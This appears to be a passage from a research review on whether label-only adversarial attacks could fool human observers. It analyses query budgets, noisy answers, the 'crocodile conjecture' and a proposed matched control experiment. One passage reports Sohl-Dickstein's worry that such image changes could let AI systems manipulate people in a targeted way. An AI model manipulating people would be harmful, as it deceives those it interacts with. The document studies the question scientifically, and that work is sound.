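The ImageNet results look better than they are because the limit of 0.2 is so loose. It allows each colour value to change by up to 51 brightness steps. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 78, more than half the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. A change this large could alter what the picture shows, so a person who named the target class might be right.

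Even with this limit, the attacker often can't find a direction that reaches the target class. On ImageNet, GuidedRay found one within 10,000 queries for only 42% of images when it had one target picture, and for 75% when it had ten. With 30 target pictures, its success rate within 1,000 queries rose from 24.6% to 50.9%. An experimenter who wanted people to see a dog could easily collect 30 pictures of dogs.

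Yuan and colleagues' figures for these starting directions are hard to reconcile. Their one-query test accepted 47% of directions on ImageNet, but only about 10% of such directions reached the target class in the scans described earlier. The difference may arise because the scans cut colour values off at black and white, while the formula for the one-query test doesn't. The lower figure may be more relevant to people, since a screen can't show values beyond black and white.

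Targeted attacks under the ℓ2 norm still produce large image changes after 2,000 queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate* reports mean distances of about 35 at best on a Swin Transformer. Using two surrogate models reduced ARS-OPT's mean distance on this network only from 38.9 to 36.5 in targeted attacks, but from 41.9 to 12.7 in untargeted attacks.

### What these rates would mean for a person

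A network without random noise that misclassifies an image will do so every time, so one wrong label is enough to count as a success. A person, however, may press the wrong button by accident. If this happens on 2% of trials, an attacker who stopped at the first wrong answer would record a success on 64% of images within 50 trials without altering any of them, which is higher than DPAttack's 55% on ResNet-50. An experimenter would therefore have to show the final image many more times, or show it to other people, before counting a success.

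The search would need changes too. In ADBA, the method of Wang and colleagues, a single wrong label in the first comparison is enough for one of the two new directions to replace the best one so far, and the attacker never rechecks that label. If neither new direction is better, the chance that one of them replaces the best direction is 10% when 5% of labels are wrong and 44% when 25% are wrong. DPAttack compares directions in a similar way and can also drop a block size after a single label.

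A version of DPAttack for people would have to repeat its comparisons or keep track of probabilities, as PopSkipJump does. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on a ResNet-18 with random noise added to its input or output as a defence. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 20 to 29 queries. But its changes to the images had an average ℓ2 length of 28 to 29, compared with 19.4 for a change of 0.05 in every colour value. DPAttack also doesn't check whether the network would give the wrong label again.

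For a rough forecast, assume that a redesigned attack loses only as much to noise as the exchange rate for random probes implies. If 10% to 25% of a person's answers are wrong, 1,000 trials are worth 250 to 640 noise-free queries, and 5,000 trials are worth 1,250 to 3,200. The results above then give these approximate success rates:

| If people resembled this network | 1,000 trials | 5,000 trials |
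|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet network, any wrong class, limit 0.05 | 70–95% | More than 90% |
| Adversarially trained ImageNet network, any wrong class, limit 0.05 | 25–50% | About 50% or more |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, any wrong class, limit probably 0.05 | 10–20% | About 20% or more |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, chosen class, limit 0.03 | Up to 20% | 35–70% |
| Standard ImageNet network, chosen class, limit 0.2 | Up to 20% | 25–35% |
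| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, chosen class, limit 0.03 | Up to 3% | 3–5% |

The first row covers ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. The lower ends of the 1,000-trial ranges in the second and third rows are cautious estimates, because half of DPAttack's successes on those networks came within about 90 queries. If 40% of answers were wrong, which is plausible for images near a person's boundary, 1,000 trials would be equivalent to only about 40 queries. The success rate in the first row would then fall to about 25–50%, and much of that success would come from the starting pattern.

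All of these are success rates on networks. They predict results with people only if people resemble the network in that row.

The first row is probably a poor guide, since changes computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter could also check for DPAttack's early advantage without a search, by adding one starting pattern to each of 100 photographs and asking for one answer per photograph. If people were as easily fooled as ResNet-50, they would misname roughly 37 of the 100 photographs.

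There is already some evidence that they wouldn't. In Elsayed and colleagues' untimed test, people confused cats and dogs in only 8.9% of the images with upside-down perturbations, even though those perturbations were larger than DPAttack's. However, the observers could choose between only two answers, so smaller mistakes would not have shown up.

The untargeted success rates are also too optimistic as a guide to experiments with people, who choose from fewer answers. ImageNet has many dog breeds among its classes, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it turns one breed into another. An observer choosing from 16 broad categories would still answer "dog". If the only choices are "cat" and "dog", there is only one possible wrong answer, so the attack is effectively targeted.

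Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that people are also more like adversarially trained networks than standard ones. If so, the last row is the closest match, with a success rate of up to 3% for 1,000 trials. This may underestimate the rate in a two-button experiment, because the CIFAR-10 network could also choose one of eight other classes.

The limit of 0.03 in that row is also strict compared with Gaziv and colleagues' limit of 30, which corresponds to changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by about 0.077. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.08 increased DPAttack's success rate from 27% to 73% with the same number of queries. An experimenter with few trials might therefore gain more from allowing larger changes than from improving the search, as long as the changes don't alter what the picture shows.

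## What a failed search for human adversarial examples would show

A search on a person can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because the trials run out before the attacker finds one. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how fragile a person would have to be for the search to succeed.

### The argument from budgets

Nobody has yet found tiny changes that make people mistake ordinary pictures for something unrelated. According to the argument from budgets, this is only weak evidence that such changes don't exist. The argument has three steps:

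1. An attacker who sees only labels needs a great many queries to find an adversarial example.
2. A person can answer only a few.
3. A search on people would therefore probably fail even if they had adversarial examples.

Parts of this argument appear in the research literature. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that the usual attack methods did not seem to apply to people, because nobody has the same access to a brain as to a network. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that people have no adversarial examples, but accept that "strictly speaking the answer is unknown". The full argument is more common in online discussions of AI safety, sometimes with a comparison to the game of Go. Researchers trained a program to beat a very strong Go program by having it play a fixed copy of that program as many times as needed. A human champion could not be held fixed in this way, because they would remember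 earlier games.

The first premise is true of only some networks. DPAttack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries, while targeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded on fewer than 6% within 5,000 queries. The premise therefore assumes that people are more like the adversarially trained network, which is part of what a search is supposed to test.

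The second premise is better supported. Most observers give around a thousand answers, though a few have given tens of thousands and two gave about 184,000 each. Many answers near a category boundary are close to guesses.

The conclusion follows only if the attacker has to search on the person. The argument from query budgets omits the evidence from the transfer studies, which searched on surrogate networks instead. However, Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even if people inevitably have adversarial examples, these need not be the same as a network's, so a search on a surrogate could miss them.

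There is also no failed search to interpret yet. No published experiment seems to have run a hard-label attack on a person.

How strongly a failed search would count against human fragility depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a hypothesis about human fragility implies that a search would succeed on a share s of photographs. Each failed search then multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 1 − s. For a person as fragile as a standard ImageNet network, the rough forecast for 1,000 trials was at least 70%, so failures on five photographs would cut the odds to about one four-hundredth of their earlier value. For a person as fragile as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in a targeted attack, the forecast was at most 3%, so the same five failures would lower the odds by only 14%.

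### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 can make a person see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this limit lets each value change by about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Using a white-box attack within the same limit, they made a standard ResNet-50 label one photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile.

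They use the standard definition of an adversarial example and emphasise two parts of it. The change must be small, because with a large enough limit an attacker could simply replace the bananas with a picture of a crocodile. The attack must also work on arbitrary images and, if it is targeted, for any class chosen beforehand. They therefore exclude three kinds of image that other researchers have sometimes called adversarial:

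- **Hard images**, which people get wrong without anyone having altered them.
- **Ambiguous images**, such as the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck.
- **Visual illusions**, which depend on a particular figure, such as the Necker cube, and can't be added to any photograph at will.

Their main reason for the conjecture is that people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change can't significantly alter an object's shape. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos, Wichmann and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture 57% to 83% of the time, depending on their design.

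This is a good reason to expect people to be much less fragile than standard networks. But it doesn't establish a limit of 0.01, because the experiment didn't measure the faintest misleading outline that can affect what people see.

Wichmann and Geirhos don't think the transfer studies refute their view. They point out that Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed pictures that extended well into peripheral vision, so even without an attack, people choosing between two answers were right only about 75% of the time. The experiment also used related pairs such as cats and dogs, so it couldn't show whether an attack can make people mistake a banana for a crocodile.

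A person can guess what a machine will call an adversarial image without being fooled by it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and networks to such educated guesses, which people based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers they could choose from.

Wichmann and Geirhos write that they would love to be proven wrong, and describe a demonstration that would convince them:

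- The observer chooses between "banana" and "crocodile".
- The picture appears for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.
- The observer looks directly at it.
- No colour value changes by more than 0.01.

There is no stated threshold for how often observers would have to answer "crocodile". A clear majority, over repeated trials and several people, would be a natural standard.

### Replies to the conjecture

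Gaziv and colleagues provide the best evidence that fairly small changes can alter what people see, but the success rates given earlier were for changes with an ℓ2 length of 30. The conjecture's limit for a 224 × 224 image is 0.01 × 388 ≈ 3.9, about an eighth of that. Even getting people to choose an intended category more than 10% of the time required a length of about 9. These results challenge the general belief that people are insensitive to small changes, but they don't refute the conjecture.

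Gaziv and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they found the changes with networks that are imperfect models of human vision. A better model might yield smaller changes that work. They also found that, for the same amount of disruption, people typically needed changes about twice as large as these adversarially trained networks did.

The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested were 2/255, or about 0.008, which is below the conjecture's limit, and they still shifted people's choices slightly. In a talk about this work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) worries that the effect could be an early sign that AI systems will be able to manipulate people in a highly targeted way. However, observers could pick the more cat-like of two versions without mistaking either for a cat, so the result shows that the changes influenced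 people's judgements, but not that people misclassified the images.

The conjecture also sets a lower standard for robustness than it may seem to. Reznik and colleagues list the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks before and after a strong set of attacks limited to 4/255, or about 0.016. The attacks succeeded on 22% to 41% of the pictures that the networks had classified correctly. The networks withstood them on most of these pictures, even though the limit was looser than 0.01 and any wrong class counted as a success. A person who withstood every change of 0.01 would still be more robust than these networks, but many individual pictures wouldn't reveal the difference.

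#### Errors under random noise

A theoretical argument suggests that people must have adversarial examples, because they sometimes misclassify noisy or naturally varied images. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a claim by Ford and others that any classifier with many input dimensions, human or machine, has adversarial examples if it makes such mistakes.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a flat boundary. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. If it causes an error with probability p, the boundary distance must be

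D = σ · z(p),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p.

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can cope with random changes up to a length of 30, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.077. If such noise made a person misname a picture 1% of the time, a flat boundary would be 2.33 × 0.077 ≈ 0.18 away. With an error rate of one in a million, the distance would be 0.37. Both values are close to the estimate of 0.12 for a standard ResNet-50.

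This doesn't prove that people are that fragile. An observer may press the wrong button or lose attention, and heavy noise can hide an object in a way that no small change could. The boundary may also be strongly curved. Still, the argument implies that much smaller changes in the right direction would cause the same errors, and a search on people could test this.

#### Fragile neurons

Researchers have also looked for adversarial examples by measuring brain activity directly, which avoids the limits of yes/no answers. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to attack the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. By slightly changing a picture of a dog, for example, the researchers could make a neuron that normally preferred pressure gauges respond strongly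 to the dog. They found these neurons about as susceptible as the units of adversarially trained networks.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that this is no evidence about the robustness of a monkey's perception as a whole. A visual system can be robust even if its individual neurons aren't, because many neurons together may represent an object's category. Lonnqvist et al. assume that the altered pictures didn't fool the monkeys, but only a test of the monkeys' behaviour could confirm this.

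Veerabadran and colleagues describe a behavioural experiment in which other researchers trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in monkeys, then used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. But the changes were not subtle, so this experiment also leaves open whether small changes would have the same effect.

### Boundary distances that a null result excludes

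The alignment formula can be turned around to show what a failed search, or null result, would rule out. If the boundary is flat and the attacker may make any change of length R, a search that reaches an alignment c finds the boundary if it lies within

D = cR.

A change of 0.05 in every colour value of a 224 × 224 image has a length of 19.4. With this length as R, and c = 0.065 after 1,000 answers without errors, the search would find a boundary up to about 1.3 away. If it fails, the boundary is probably farther away. The table gives the corresponding distances for longer searches and noisier answers.

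| Answers | No errors | 25% flipped at random | 40% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 184,000 | 13 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

The estimated boundary distance is about 0.12 for a standard ResNet-50 and at least 4.9 for a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 4/255. A failed search of 1,000 trials would therefore be evidence that people are not as fragile as the standard network, even if 25% of their answers were wrong. It would be almost no evidence about whether they are as fragile as the robust network, because a search would probably miss that degree of fragility even with 10,000 error-free answers.

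A null result would also be evidence against the flat-boundary version of the argument from noise, because the distances in those examples, 0.18 and 0.37, are below 0.6. The person might still have adversarial examples, but errors under random noise would no longer be a good reason to expect them so close to the original picture.

These distances are optimistic because real boundaries are curved. After 1,000 queries on a standard ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's changes were about five times as large as the flat-boundary formula predicts. If a search on people missed the prediction by the same factor, the excluded distance with 25% wrong answers would drop from 0.6 to about 0.13, barely enough to detect the fragility of a standard network. Newer attacks do much better on standard networks, partly because their starting patterns happen to suit those networks, but the same patterns may not suit people.

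The argument from budgets is right that a search of this size could miss changes that work, as the results of Gaziv and colleagues show. If an experimenter allowed changes of length 30, as they did, and collected 1,000 error-free answers, the search would find a flat boundary up to about 2 away. Human boundaries seem to be several times farther away, so the search would probably fail, even though changes of the same length found with an adversarially trained network usually work.

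A search would be an even weaker test of the crocodile conjecture. Its limit of 0.01 is an ℓ∞ limit, which reduces the usable alignment to 0.80 of its value, as before. With R = 3.9, the excluded distances are then

- 0.20 for 1,000 answers without errors
- 0.10 for 1,000 answers with 25% flipped
- 1.2 for 184,000 answers with 25% flipped.

The second value is below the estimated distance for a standard ResNet-50, so at this limit an ordinary search could fail on a person who was as fragile as a standard network. Even the longest search could miss a counterexample, because a perfectly chosen change of 0.01 can cross a flat boundary up to 3.1 away. The conjecture also concerns one chosen wrong class, whose boundary is usually farther away than the nearest one. Searching with a surrogate network is therefore much more promising.

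Wichmann and Geirhos argue that failing to train a particular network to do a task shows only that this network failed with that data and training method, whereas one success shows that the task is possible. Similarly, one convincing case of people calling a banana a crocodile would refute the conjecture, but a failed search would rule out only what that search could have found.

### A control with the same budget

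Instead of relying on the flat-boundary formula, an experimenter could run the same search on networks whose boundary distances are already known, at least approximately. If the search failed on a fragile network too, its failure on people would mean little. The control would work as follows:

1. **Choose networks with a range of boundary distances.** The experimenter could include a standard ResNet-50, the four networks listed by Reznik and colleagues, and others in between. A white-box attack on each photograph gives an upper limit for its boundary distance, because it finds a change that works but may miss a smaller one.
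2. **Give the networks the same task.** They should see the same photographs and choose from the same categories as the people. The experimenter should also round their images to the brightness steps that the screen can show, since otherwise the networks could respond to changes that no observer ever sees.
3. **Add the same noise.** The experimenter first measures people's inconsistency with the double-pass method, then makes the networks equally inconsistent. A fixed rate of random flips would be too simple, because people make more errors near a boundary.
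4. **Run the same search.** The perturbation limit, the number of trials and the rule for confirming a success must all be the same. Network answers are cheap, so the experimenter can repeat the search thousands of times.

For the third step, the experimenter could use a method from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues called logit sampling. The network draws its answer at random, with higher-scoring classes more likely, instead of always returning the class with the highest score. A temperature setting controls how random the answers are. Clear images still get consistent answers, while images near the boundary get mixed ones. The experimenter can add a small rate of purely random answers to represent lapses.

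The control would show how the success rate falls as the boundary distance grows. For example, if the search succeeded on 95% of photographs with a boundary distance of up to 0.5 and on 5% at a distance of 5, a failure on people would be strong evidence against a distance of up to 0.5 but almost none against a distance of 5. Each person also has to see enough different photographs, since one photograph might be unusually robust.

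In the closest existing test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared PopSkipJump with three white-box attacks on 100 handwritten digits and 50 CIFAR-10 images. The white-box attacks used exact gradients, while PopSkipJump had only noisy labels, sampled from the logits at several temperatures. PopSkipJump's changes to the images were still about as small. With enough queries, a search with noisy labels can therefore find changes nearly as small as the best ones white-box methods find.

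That comparison doesn't show what an attack can achieve with a human-scale budget, because PopSkipJump used as many queries as the noise required. To measure the final result, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used the network's true probabilities to locate the boundary exactly. An experimenter testing a person would need extra trials to locate it.

Gaziv and colleagues showed the same altered images to people and to networks that hadn't helped make them, and found that people need changes about twice as large as the networks do. They compared the effects of finished images, not how well a search could find such images. No published study seems to have run the same hard-label search on people and on networks with matched noise and budgets.

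Such a study would also need to show that the search can work on people, because it could fail when observers are tired or inattentive, a problem networks don't have. The experimenter could test this by including one direction known to work among others that don't. For instance, the search could be restricted to mixtures of 100 patterns. One would be a change, generated with an adversarially trained network, that had already made other observers misname the picture. With 1,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, the formula predicts an alignment of 0.78 between the direction found and that pattern, so a change of length 30 in the direction found would contain about 23 units of the pattern. If the search couldn't find even this pattern, its failure in the full space of images would be stronger evidence of a problem with the experiment than of robust human vision.
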